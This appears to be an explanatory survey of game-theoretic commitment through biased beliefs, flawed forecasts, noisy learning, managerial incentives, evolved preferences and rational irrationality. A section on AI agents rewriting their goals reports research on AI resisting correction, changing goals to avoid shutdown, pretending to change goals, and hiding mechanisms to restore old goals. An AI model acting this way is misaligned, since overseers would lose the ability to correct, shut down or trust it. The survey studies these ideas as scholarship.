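In a zero-sum game, a bias cannot raise a player's equilibrium payoff, because an opponent who lost by it would do better to drop his own bias and take the payoff he can guarantee himself. If one player has a strictly dominant action, biases can only lead to a Nash equilibrium, because she will choose that action whatever she believes. Biased beliefs therefore cannot produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

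They can if the players have a further option. In another of Heller and Winter's examples, two players get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 11 and the other gets 0. Either can also withdraw, which gives both 0. Suppose each mistakes the other's cooperation for withdrawal but recognizes defection. A player who expects the other to withdraw will get 0 whatever she does, so she is willing to cooperate. If the other defects even occasionally, she defects too. Both therefore cooperate and get 10. Nobody withdraws, just as nobody uses the painful action in Deng and Conitzer's example. But this bias isn't monotone, and it is hard to see why anyone would have it.

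### How a bias lasts and how others notice it

One objection is that the bias helps only if opponents can see it and the player can't shed it. If firm 2 doesn't notice firm 1's delusion, it keeps producing 1/3, and firm 1 earns only 1/12. If firm 2 notices with probability p, firm 1 gains from the full delusion only when p is above 2/3.

A firm can gain from a milder bias even when its rival is less likely to notice it. Heller and Winter find an equilibrium of the duopoly for every p, where p is the chance that a firm notices a change in its rival's bias. When p is 1/2, firm 1 believes that firm 2 will produce 0.2, so it produces 0.4. Firm 2 responds with 0.3, and firm 1 earns 0.12. Firm 1's profit falls towards 1/9 as p approaches 0.

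Heller and Winter suggest that some sources of bias are both hard to give up and easy to see, such as reading newspapers with a particular political slant, following a religion or ideology passionately, or having traits like narcissism and naivety. A principal might also appoint an agent who has the bias. In their main interpretation, profitable biases spread without anyone choosing them, because newcomers to a population imitate its successful members. Opponents need to recognize the biased players and learn how they act, but don't need to know what they believe. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) also models selection among biased and unbiased ways of reasoning about others.

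This explains how a bias could survive in a population, but it explains less well why firm 1 would keep expecting a price of 1/2 when it keeps seeing 1/4. Heller and Winter answer that learning corrects a belief when the evidence is decisive or the belief does harm, but may reinforce a belief that benefits its holder.

He and Libgober (2025), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, offer a more specific answer. Their players learn from data, but the explanations they consider don't include the true one. One useful mistake resembles the "illusion of control", the belief that the outcome depends only on one's own choice. In the duopoly, suppose firm 1 makes this mistake and firm 2 always responds optimally. Whenever firm 1 produces q, firm 2 produces (1 − q)/2, so the price is also (1 − q)/2. Firm 1 attributes this relationship between its output and the price to customer demand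 alone. It concludes that 1/2 is its best output and expects a price of 1/4. The actual price is also 1/4, so firm 1 never sees evidence of its mistake.

A player like this can also adapt. If demand doubled, firm 1 would learn the new relation between its output and the price and again settle on the leader's output. A fixed false belief can't adjust when different games require different commitments. He and Libgober identify conditions under which only a mistaken theory that lets its holders learn can outperform accurate beliefs. They also find that a mistaken theory can do badly when few people hold it and well when most do, because its holders learn different things from playing one another than from playing everyone else. Their model still assumes that players can tell which group an opponent belongs to.

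Direct evidence for strategic bias is thin. Heller and Winter cite an experiment by Babcock and Loewenstein in which people negotiated as plaintiff or defendant in a real court case. Their predictions of the court's decision depended on which side they represented, but this may be because people like to think they are in the right. Heller and Winter propose a better test, asking players to predict the behavior of both their own opponent and someone in the same role playing against another person. If the bias is strategic, the second prediction should be more accurate.

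### When a better forecast gives a worse result

Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, study players who rely on a forecast of some fact that their opponents already know. For example, a park ranger might plan patrols using a model that predicts where elephants are, while poachers know where the elephants are and can observe the patrols. Handina and colleagues prove that a player can do better with a false forecast than with the truth and, for a quite different reason, that a player can do better with the less accurate of two forecasts.

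For the first, suppose Row picks a number a and Column picks a number b, both between 0 and 1. Column's best choice is always b = a/2 + 1/4. Row's payoff is b − (a − b)²/2, so she wants Column's number to be high and her own to be close to it. If she knows the true situation, in the only equilibrium both choose 1/2, and her payoff is 1/2.

Now suppose she wrongly predicts that any number below 3/4 would be disastrous for her. She picks 3/4, the closest number to Column's that she thinks is safe, and he responds with 5/8. Her real payoff is 79/128, or about 0.62. Her mistake has the same effect as visibly giving up every number below 3/4.

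Mispredicting helps Row only because she could not otherwise commit to an action. If she could, she would choose 1, Column would respond with 3/4, and she would get about 0.72. No misprediction could improve on that, because with accurate predictions she would already choose the best action given how Column will respond.

In the second result, a defender divides one unit of patrol effort among nine sites, and an attacker who sees the division chooses one site to attack. If the attacked site is worth v and has a share x of the effort, the defender gets v(2x − 1) and the attacker gets v(1 − 2x). The sites' true values are 1, 0, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 0, 1, so the fifth is worth the most.

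| Forecast | Total error over the nine sites | Resulting patrol | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every site is worth 1 | 4 | Equal effort everywhere | −2.33 |
| The fifth site is worth 9 and the rest nothing | 12 | More than half at the fifth site | −1 at worst |

The first forecast is closer to the truth, but a patrol based on it leaves the most valuable site almost unprotected. The second greatly exaggerates that site's value, so the patrol protects it. Commitment cannot explain the difference, because the game is zero-sum. A perfect forecast would do better than either, since the best patrol for the true values gives the defender about −0.79. The usual measures of error count a mistake about any site equally, whether or not it affects the patrol.

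Handina and colleagues tested this idea with the tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park in Namibia and passenger numbers from 123 subway stations in Manhattan. They trained some models only to predict accurately and others partly on the payoff of the resulting patrols. In the elephant game, the model with the best payoff had about four times the average error of the accuracy-trained model, but it reduced the defender's loss from 0.83 to 0.17. In the subway game, the best-payoff model had nearly twice the error and reduced the loss by about 8 percent. The defender moves first in both games, so a perfect forecast would again have been hard to beat, and the models with better payoffs gained by making their errors where they did less harm.

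Small errors can matter a lot in such games because a slight change in the patrol may send the attacker to a different site. Handina and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, at least about half of all possible patrols in games with many sites are very close to one that would send the attacker to a different site. They also assume that the attacker knows the true values, which a real poacher may not.

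### When noisy learners do better

Players can also differ in how reliably they recognize the better of two actions. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, give the model behind the Max Planck Institute's office-kitchen example. Two players repeat a game many times. At each step, one of them, chosen at random, compares the current payoff with what the other action would have earned. If switching would raise the payoff by d, that player switches with probability

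1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

The number β is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0 the player chooses between the two actions with equal probability, and at very high values the player almost always picks the better one. Over a longer period β evolves, because players with higher average payoffs have more offspring.

In one of their snowdrift games, both players get 1 if they share a job. If only one does it, that player gets 0.1 and the other gets 1.5. If neither does, both get 0. The table gives average payoffs calculated from the model for two levels of sensitivity, with the row player's payoff first.

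| | The other has β = 2 | The other has β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Player has β = 2 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.74, 0.63 |
| Player has β = 16 | 0.63, 0.74 | 0.73, 0.73 |

When the two players differ in sensitivity, the noisier player earns more. If he is doing the job alone, stopping lowers his payoff by only 0.1, so he stops 45 percent of the time when he gets a chance to switch. The sensitive player can then gain 0.1 by doing the job, and she usually takes it over. She then stops only 17 percent of the time. He is also less likely to give up his free ride, because he would lose 0.5. The players therefore spend more time in the arrangement he prefers. But the advantage of choosing a different sensitivity from the other player's is only about 0.01 in this example.

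When Couto and colleagues let sensitivity evolve in this game, it rises from 0 and stops at 5.58. To see how general this is, they set the payoff to −B for doing the job alone, 1 − A for leaving it to the other, 1 for sharing it and 0 when both neglect it. The game is a snowdrift game when A and B are both negative. Sensitivity stops rising at a finite level if B > A or B < A − 1. In both ranges, a player loses less by deviating from her worse equilibrium than from her better one.

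Row and Column's game of Chicken falls outside these ranges. When one driver swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves would lose 6 by switching moves, while the other would lose only 2. Noise would therefore tend to move a player out of the better equilibrium, and selection favours ever greater sensitivity.

Couto and colleagues also find finite levels under four other learning rules and in some three-player games, although the details vary. A noisy player's opponent only has to react to what that player does, and doesn't have to know about the noise. The noisy player must also be unable to become more sensitive quickly.

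### Competing sellers of predictions

A firm that sells predictions may do better with a less accurate model if its mistakes differ from its rivals'. *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) models a market in which each customer chooses at random among the firms that predict correctly for that customer. With two firms, each wins all the customers that only it predicts correctly and half of those that both predict correctly. Its market share is therefore half the sum of its accuracy and the share of customers that only it predicts correctly.

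Suppose one available model is right for 80 percent of customers and another for 70 percent, and for 15 percent of all customers only the second is right. If a firm's rival uses the first model, the firm gets 40 percent of the market by using it too and 42.5 percent by using the second. The less accurate model gives the firm a larger share because the 15 percent of customers that only it gets right is more than the 10 percentage points of accuracy the firm gives up. If that 15 percent were only 5 percent, the second model would give the firm 37.5 percent of the market, and the firm would do better to copy its rival.

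Einav and Rosenfeld compare this market to Chicken because both firms want their models to differ, but each would rather have the better one. When the models differ, the firm with the more accurate one always has the larger market share. The less accurate firm still does better than it would by copying its rival. Einav and Rosenfeld prove that, in equilibrium, neither firm's share can be more than twice the other's.

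When three firms compete, the least accurate can win the largest market share. In an experiment on predicting whether criminal defendants would be arrested again, all three firms started with the same accurate model, then took turns changing their models to gain market share. The first to move ended up with 36 percent of the market, although its model was right less than half the time. Its model was the only correct one for 28.5 percent of customers, while the other two firms mostly competed for the same people.

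With two firms, the second mover did better in most of the experiments, by 3.6 percentage points on average. The first mover in these markets chooses the best response to its rival's current model without considering how the rival will react, so it doesn't commit as a leader would.

The model also assumes that customers can tell which firm is right about them. Einav and Rosenfeld think this may be reasonable for recommendations, which people can judge by their own tastes. If customers had to rely on each firm's overall record, few would choose one that was wrong more than half the time.

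### Telling the reasons apart

In all three examples, inaccuracy works as a commitment because the inaccurate player gains only if others respond to it. The inaccuracy therefore has to last long enough for them to respond. If the others' actions are held fixed, Firm 1's delusion lowers its profit from 1/9 to 1/12, and Row's false alarm lowers her payoff from 0.5 to about 0.47 when Column stays at 1/2. A noisy learner also loses, because it chooses the worse action more often.

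The seller of predictions gains from using a less accurate model even if its rival never reacts. With the rival's model fixed, the seller's share still rises from 40 to 42.5 percent, because it reaches customers for whom the rival's predictions are wrong. The seller therefore doesn't need to convince anyone that it is stuck with the less accurate model.

The defender of the nine sites does better with the forecast that has the larger total error because it happens to be right about which site needs the most protection, not because it is less accurate overall. A measure that weighted errors by their effect on the patrol would rank that forecast first.

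## Changing one's own goals or appointing an agent with other goals

A change of goals, like a false belief, can make a player act against her real interests in a way that changes what others do, but it leaves her beliefs accurate and all her actions available. In the game where Row gained by giving up top, suppose she instead visibly acquires a dislike of top that outweighs the extra 1 it gives her. She will then play bottom, so Column plays left. Her material payoff, meaning her payoff by her original goals, rises from 2 to 3, just as it did when she made top impossible.

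Changing a goal, unlike removing an action, can also make a player's choice depend on what the other player does. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) studies players who commit by treating different outcomes as equally good. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player facing a cooperator gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If both players visibly regard 3 and 4 as equally good, neither has a reason to defect against a cooperator, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Each would still defect against a defector, since that gives 1 instead of 0. If Row went back to preferring 4 to 3, Column would expect her to defect and would defect too, so she would get 1 instead of 3. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the players will cooperate only if each expects the other to.

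A player who can't change her own goals may be able to hand the decision to someone whose goals differ. Schelling's examples include using sadists to guard prisoners and giving authority to a military commander whose motives everyone knows. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, applies the idea to a company that wants to keep a rival out of its market. Suppose firm B earns 10 as a monopolist. If firm A enters and B accommodates it, each earns 4. If B starts a price war instead, B earns 1 and A loses 2. An owner who cares about profit would accommodate, so A enters. But if B's manager hates losing customers and would fight, A stays out and B earns 10. Firms that aim for maximum profit therefore don't always earn the most.

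### Paying a manager to sell more

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) study owners who care only about profit but can give their managers other incentives. The owners first choose contracts simultaneously. The managers then learn each other's contracts and compete.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price exceeds the unit cost by 12 − Q, where Q is the total quantity sold. If both managers maximize profit, each firm's best quantity is half the difference between 12 and the other firm's quantity. Each firm then sells 4 units at a profit of 4 per unit, for a total profit of 16.

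Suppose the first owner has her manager count each unit sold as worth 3 more than the profit on it. The manager maximizes q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) + 3q₁, so his best quantity is (15 − q₂)/2. The second firm's is still (12 − q₁)/2. The first firm therefore sells 6 and earns 18, while the second sells 3 and earns 9. These are again the results for a leader and a follower. The incentive needn't cost the owner anything, because she can lower the manager's fixed salary until his total pay is what he could earn elsewhere.

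The second owner can do the same. If the two incentives are worth s₁ and s₂ per unit, the first firm earns

(12 − s₁ − s₂)(12 + 2s₁ − s₂)/9

which is highest when s₁ = 3 − s₂/4. The second owner faces the same problem, so in equilibrium both choose 2.4. Each firm then sells 4.8 and earns 11.52.

| | Second owner adds no incentive | Second owner adds 2.4 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| First owner adds no incentive | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
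| First owner adds 2.4 per unit | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

With only these two contracts available, the owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both add the incentive, the price falls by 1.6, which benefits their customers.

Fershtman and Judd use contracts that reward a mixture of profit and sales revenue. If a unit costs 12 to make, an incentive of 2.4 per unit means giving profit 80 percent of the weight and revenue 20 percent. If a unit costs only 2, the weight on profit has to be minus 20 percent, so the owner penalizes the manager for making a profit. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it wants its manager to maximize profit. The best incentive is also small when there are many firms. In this example it is about 1.07 per unit with ten firms and about 0.12 with a hundred.

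To avoid being exploited, an owner could order her manager to sell exactly 4. The other owner's best response would then be to sell 4 too, and both would earn 16. Fershtman and Judd accept that owners would probably settle on such orders if they knew demand in advance. When demand is uncertain, a fixed order is costly because it prevents the manager from selling more when customers want more. A manager with a distorted goal can still adapt to demand, though his flexibility also lets rivals influence him.

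### Competing on price

Owners want the opposite distortion if their firms set prices. The two shops at opposite ends of a street each charge 1 and earn 1/2 if both maximize profit. If one owner makes her manager count each sale as costing 0.75 more than it does, he raises his price to 1.5, and the rival raises its price to 1.25. The first shop now earns about 0.56 and the rival about 0.78, so the commitment helps the rival more than the shop that makes it.

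If both owners choose such penalties optimally, each sets a penalty of 1 per sale. Both shops then charge 2 and earn 1, the same outcome that exaggerated beliefs about the rival's price produced. Fershtman and Judd prove that owners will penalize sales whenever firms with differentiated products compete on price and demand is linear. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also finds that delegation brings firms that compete on quantity closer to perfect competition, and firms that compete on price closer to collusion.

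The contrast depends on which contracts owners can write. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) shows that, with linear demand and constant costs, the contrast disappears if a manager's incentives can also depend on the rival's profit. Fershtman and Judd exclude such contracts because a firm knows less about its rival's profit than about its own, and because rewarding a manager for the rival's profit might count as illegal collusion.

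### Contracts that rivals cannot see

These results assume that each manager knows the other's contract. Fershtman and Judd think managers would learn the contracts over time, since firms seldom change them, and that each owner would want hers known. But an owner would also want to cancel the incentive secretly. If the second firm believes that the first manager counts an extra 3 per unit, it sells 3. Without the incentive, the first manager would then sell 4.5 and earn the owner 20.25 instead of 18. A rival that can't see the contract will expect this, so it sells 4 and both firms earn 16 again.

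Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proves more generally that hidden contracts can lead to the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as no delegation. This holds if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between owner and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions typically fail, and that a hidden contract can then commit an agent as a side effect. For example, an owner may pay commission only because her salesman would otherwise be lazy. Rivals who know that the trade needs commissions can expect him to sell aggressively without seeing his contract.

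Announcing a contract may not be enough either, because the owner and the agent can change it in private. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, find that an announcement can still have some effect, depending on how the agents' actions respond to each other and how each agent's actions affect the opposing owner.

### Tastes that help their owners

A useful goal can also spread without anyone choosing it. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to model this, called indirect evolution. In these models, preferences determine how individuals act, their actions determine their material success, and the preferences of successful individuals become more common.

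A taste for revenge is a simple case. Suppose a thief can take 2 from a victim, who can then spend 1 to make the thief lose 3. A victim who cares only about material payoffs won't retaliate, because that would raise the loss from 2 to 3. If thieves can recognize vengeful people, they leave them alone, and the vengeful lose nothing. If thieves recognize them only with probability p and otherwise rob them, the vengeful lose 3(1 − p) on average, which is less than 2 when p is above 1/3. Güth's *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995) finds that individuals with such a taste can be more successful, even though retaliation comes too late to prevent the harm. In the late 1980s Robert Frank argued similarly that recognizable emotions can benefit those who have them by changing how others act.

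When thieves can't recognize vengeful people at all, a small vengeful minority dies out, because its members lose 3 from each theft while everyone else loses 2. If more than two thirds of the population is already vengeful, thieves expect to lose by stealing, so nobody steals. Vengeful people then never have to take revenge, and their taste for it doesn't put them at a disadvantage. The taste survives only as long as thefts don't happen by mistake.

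Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, study how preferences evolve in two-person games in general. When players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a population of defectors is not stable. Newcomers who cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else get 3 from each other and 1 from the rest, while the defectors always get 1. When preferences are hidden, newcomers can't recognize each other, and a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs. Unselfish preferences may still persist, but only if they lead to behavior that selfish players would also have no reason to change.

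A player nearly always gains from some distortion of its goals when others can see it. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove this for almost every game and almost every kind of distortion. It holds because a small distortion hardly changes how well a player responds to the others, but can noticeably change what they do. In the quantity game, an incentive of 0.1 per unit would lower the first firm's profit by only 0.0025 if its rival didn't react, but when the rival does react, the firm gains about 0.13. The paper also shows that selection need not favour pure payoff maximizers when players see each other's preferences imperfectly.

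The population doesn't necessarily benefit. If firms can differ only in how much weight they give to sales, selection leads all of them to an incentive of 2.4 and earnings of 11.52, well below the 16 each would earn if they all simply maximized profit. Dekel and colleagues find efficient outcomes because their model allows any preferences to appear, including those that lead their holders to treat one another differently from outsiders. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that when individuals can choose their partners, both selfish and efficient preferences can fail to prevail.

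In a single game, an individual might do as well with a fixed habit as with a concern for others. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* assumes that complicated strategies carry a penalty and finds that selection in a single game then favours a simple fixed action. Across many games, having a separate habit for each brings a large penalty, and a general concern for others can be stable again.

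### Agents that can rewrite their goals

An artificial agent with access to its own program might change its goals directly, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that it would usually want to preserve them. An agent that wants paperclips would judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, and the switch would usually lead to fewer.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether an agent would change its own goals depends on how it evaluates its future. In the paper's model, every action has two parts, an act in the world and a choice of the agent's next goal. The goal is a utility function, which scores each situation from 0 to 1. The agent adds up the scores of future steps, giving later ones less weight.

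One example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every situation a score of 1. Suppose each step counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. If the program keeps its goal, it will average 0.6 per step, for a total of 6. If it changes the goal, it will play aimlessly and average 0.1 per step as measured by its original goal, for a total of 1.

- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the goal it will have then. It values the change at 10, the highest possible total, and makes it.
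- An "ignorant" agent doesn't take into account that a new goal will change its play. It expects 6 either way, so it may change its goal by accident.
- A "realistic" agent foresees the aimless play and judges it by its present goal. It compares 1 with 6 and leaves the goal alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will modify itself only in ways that keep its actions optimal by its original goal. They call self-modification harmless in this case, but note that such an agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal.

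The proof assumes that what the agent observes next cannot depend on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues treat this assumption as mainly technical, but it rules out other players who see the agent's goal and respond to it. Under this assumption, the second firm in the quantity game would keep selling 4 whatever incentive the first manager had. With an incentive of 3, the first firm would sell 5.5 and earn 13.75 instead of 16, so its owner would not change the manager's goal. The theorem therefore applies to an agent deciding alone, as does the result that free information never hurts.

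### Bargaining as a reason to change goals

Omohundro himself made an exception for agents that face opponents. Such an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and reveal it, to deter attacks. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this exception. In its opening story, the programmers of a paperclip-making agent fear it and consider turning it off. A promise to look after them would not be credible, because the agent would break it once it no longer feared them. So the agent changes its goal to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off.

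Miller and colleagues give three conditions that an agent's change of goal will usually have to meet. The agent must expect the change to advance its old goal, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goal at least partly. The last condition matters because the agent could otherwise keep its old goal and pretend to have the new one. That doesn't work here because the programmers respond to what the agent wants as well as to what it has done so far.

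They describe several uses for a new goal:

- Promises and threats: an agent that hates breaking its word can credibly promise a reward, or threaten a punishment, that it would otherwise have no reason to deliver.
- Bargaining: if two agents must agree on how to split $100, one that would find less than $80 unbearable will probably get $80.
- Blackmail: an agent that hates giving in is a poor target. It could also protect itself against people who threaten something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it would justify paying them.
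- Hostility: an agent that wants paperclips could acquire a horror of green ones. Enemies who wanted to hurt it would then make green paperclips, which serves its original goal.

Total honesty does not always help an agent. Suppose an agent defends a castle worth 100, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and raids the fields, doing 10 in damage, if it can't tell. An agent that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong when it is, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the agent loses 50 on average. An agent known to lie loses only 10, because the attacker learns nothing from what it says.

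Miller and colleagues argue against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal in any environment. They reason that a more intelligent agent would see more opportunities to gain by changing its goal, so its goal would depend partly on its intelligence. They accept the weaker claim that each such combination is possible in some environment, and they don't think their argument makes advanced AI any less dangerous.

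### Would others believe the change, and would it last?

The hardest condition to meet is that others can observe the goal. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, an agent serves its old goal even better if it only pretends to change, so others will want evidence that is hard to fake. They suggest that the agent could show its code, perhaps to a program that reports only the agent's goals, or that its actions would reveal its goals. But an agent's past actions reveal little about a goal it has just adopted, and an agent that is only pretending can easily behave well while others are still strong enough to punish it for behaving badly. If the evidence is poor, the agent is in the same position as an owner with a secret contract.

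An agent that can change its goal once can perhaps change it again. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues implies that an agent that has really come to value keeping promises will want to go on valuing it, which helps the agent's partners. But the earlier version of the agent had a reason to plant a hidden mechanism that would later restore the old goal. Miller and colleagues expect the change to take more resources because the new version will search for such a mechanism, and they expect others to trust the agent less because one might exist.

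A second change of goals can also defeat the purpose of the first. Suppose a paperclip maker allies itself with a thumbtack maker, and both come to value the two products equally. A stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave them with 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, while giving in would produce 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Giving in is better by their shared goal, so the paperclip maker ends up with nothing it originally wanted. It could have guarded against this by committing in advance to refuse any change that was bad for paperclips. But its partner would then have had less reason to trust it, because it would still judge all later changes by its old goal.

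If others know that an agent can visibly change its own goals, they can demand that it do so. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a brain scanner who makes this demand at gunpoint. A preference for resisting blackmail would help only if the agent could define blackmail, and Miller and colleagues admit that they can't clearly distinguish it from hard bargaining, or from a café's refusal to serve coffee to someone who won't pay. Also, if two agents dividing $100 both insist on $80, they get nothing.

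Changing a goal is also a drastic way to make a promise believable if a narrower commitment would do. The agent could place the promised reward with a third party, or build a separate agent with the desired goal and let it negotiate, as the two owners do with their managers. It might also adopt a decision rule under which it keeps promises without any new desire to do so, which Miller and colleagues mention but set aside. They explain that reputation may not be enough, because a single betrayal may be worth more than a good reputation, and an agent that can repair its reputation by changing its goals has less to lose. But they don't show that changing goals would be better than the other alternatives.

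It also isn't safe to assume that an agent will preserve its goals. The usual argument claims only that, for a wide range of goals and situations, keeping a goal helps to achieve it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticizes a similar argument about self-preservation, pointing out that what helps with one of an agent's goals may not help with its goals as a whole. An agent much more powerful than everyone around it has little reason to change its goal, since it needn't care how others treat it, but an agent that depends on others who can read its goals may well have a reason to change them.

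Miller and colleagues consider many equally advanced agents that compete for the means to survive and cannot agree to compete less. Each could gain a slight advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal to influence the others, so they might all end up with nearly the same goal. This assumes that more of this influence always brings more resources. In the quantity game it doesn't, because the first firm gains most from an incentive of 3 per unit and does worse with an incentive above 6 than with none. Miller and colleagues present convergence only as a possibility, and note that a mixture of aggressive and passive agents can persist if, as in Chicken, aggressive agents do well against passive ones but badly against each other.

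## Whether it is rational to make oneself irrational

A player who has visibly changed her goals still acts sensibly by the new ones. A more drastic step is to stop acting sensibly at all. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives an example based on Schelling's work. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children unless the man opens his safe within five minutes. If the man opens it, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber will probably shoot a child to show that he is serious.

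The man drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber to kill the children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he complains of agony and asks for more. Threats can no longer influence him, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill a man in no state to write down a number plate.

Until the drug wears off, the man does harmful things. In a later version of the story, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The puzzle is whether burning them is rational, and it comes from four claims that can't all be true:

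1. It was rational to take the drug, because that was the best way to protect the family.
2. It would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber is still there.
3. Burning the manuscripts is irrational, because it does the man nothing but harm.
4. If it is rational to acquire a disposition, and irrational to get rid of it, then it can't be irrational to act on it. (A disposition is a settled tendency to act in a certain way.)

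Parfit rejects the fourth claim. The man's acts are irrational even though it was rational for him to make himself irrational. He couldn't have avoided irrationality altogether, since refusing the drug would have been irrational too.

Parfit also gives the less dramatic example of Kate, a writer who thinks her interests consist only of her own happiness. Her strongest desire, however, is to make her books as good as possible. This desire often leads her to work until she is exhausted and depressed, which she considers irrational. But without it her work would bore her, and she would be less happy overall. So she has reason to keep a desire that makes her act against her own interests.

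### Gauthier's answer

The philosopher David Gauthier accepts the fourth claim and gives up the third. On the usual self-interest theory, an act is rational if the agent can expect it to turn out best for her. Gauthier applies this test only to dispositions, and counts an act as rational if it comes from a disposition that is best for the agent to have.

He aimed to show that it is rational to keep a promise even when one would gain by breaking it. According to Darwall (2022), he objected that the usual theory defeats itself. Because others won't make agreements with them, people who follow the theory are likely to do worse by its own measure than people who keep their agreements.

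Gauthier's first reply to the robber case was that the man's crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, therefore changes the story so that the robber sees the man drink the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts then serves no purpose, but it is still rational on Gauthier's view.

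A second example is a stronger objection to Gauthier's view. Two people share a desert island, and neither can hide what he is like. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he can make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. The man with the bomb can see this, so he has no reason to threaten him. But one day he forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut. Parfit tests three versions of Gauthier's principle on this case and on a promise that someone could secretly break.

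| It is rational to act on a disposition if | Refuse the coconut and die? | Keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring it seemed best at the time | Yes | Yes |
| Acquiring it still seems to have been best for one's life as a whole | Yes, if it once saved one's life | Yes |
| Having it now seems best | No | No |

Gauthier began with the first version and accepted that the islander should let himself be blown up. He later moved to the second, which lets the islander abandon a disposition that has turned out to be a mistake. Parfit then supposes that ignoring threats once saved the islander's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Under the second version, the islander should still die for a coconut. Under the third, he need not, but people may also break promises, because being trustworthy helps a person while she is negotiating an agreement and may bring her only losses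 once her partner has done his part. Gauthier needs a principle that requires people to keep such promises without requiring the islander to die for a coconut, and none of the three versions provides one.

Gauthier argued that anyone who accepts a policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit replies that the policy requires only the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. This reply fits the robber case well. It fits less well when someone has no drug, will be calm and free to choose at the time of the act, and already believes that the act will be irrational. The strongest objection to Parfit's view is that such a person may be unable to acquire the disposition at all. Parfit allows that acquiring it may be harder, and may take drugs or hypnosis, but points out that Gauthier's solution has a similar problem. People can't easily make themselves believe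 that a pointless act is rational just because the belief would be useful.

### Intending to do something pointless

The philosopher Gregory Kavka had raised this difficulty in a 1978 article on nuclear deterrence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a country faces a 20 percent chance of an attack that would cause it a loss of 100. If it sincerely intends to retaliate, the chance falls to 2 percent, but retaliating would add 50 to its loss and achieve nothing. The intention reduces its expected loss from 20 to 3, so forming that intention seems rational. But a rational leader knows that she would have no reason to retaliate after an attack, so it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to.

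Gauthier and the philosopher David Lewis agreed that forming the intention to retaliate could be rational. Gauthier inferred that retaliating would then be rational too, but Lewis denied this. *Just Imagine* (2023) notes that the same problem arises for someone who wants to stop a partner from cheating.

A deterrent intention is conditional, and if it works, nobody has to act on it. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, considers an unconditional intention instead. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if it detects the intention, the money will be in your account by ten the next morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

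A million dollars is worth a day's illness, so you would gladly drink the toxin if you had to. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that, so you will have no reason to make yourself ill. If you know this at midnight, you expect to change your mind, so you don't intend to drink.

The billionaire's contract rules out ordinary commitments that would solve the problem, such as arranging that if you fail to drink, all your assets go to a political party you dislike or a hired killer murders you. It also rules out hypnosis and deliberate forgetting, so you can get the money only through your own reasoning.

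Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they want to, just as they can't believe whatever they want to. Evidence constrains beliefs, and reasons for acting constrain intentions. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. If he is right, a purely rational player can't make a threat or promise credible just by resolving to carry it out, even to an opponent who can read her mind.

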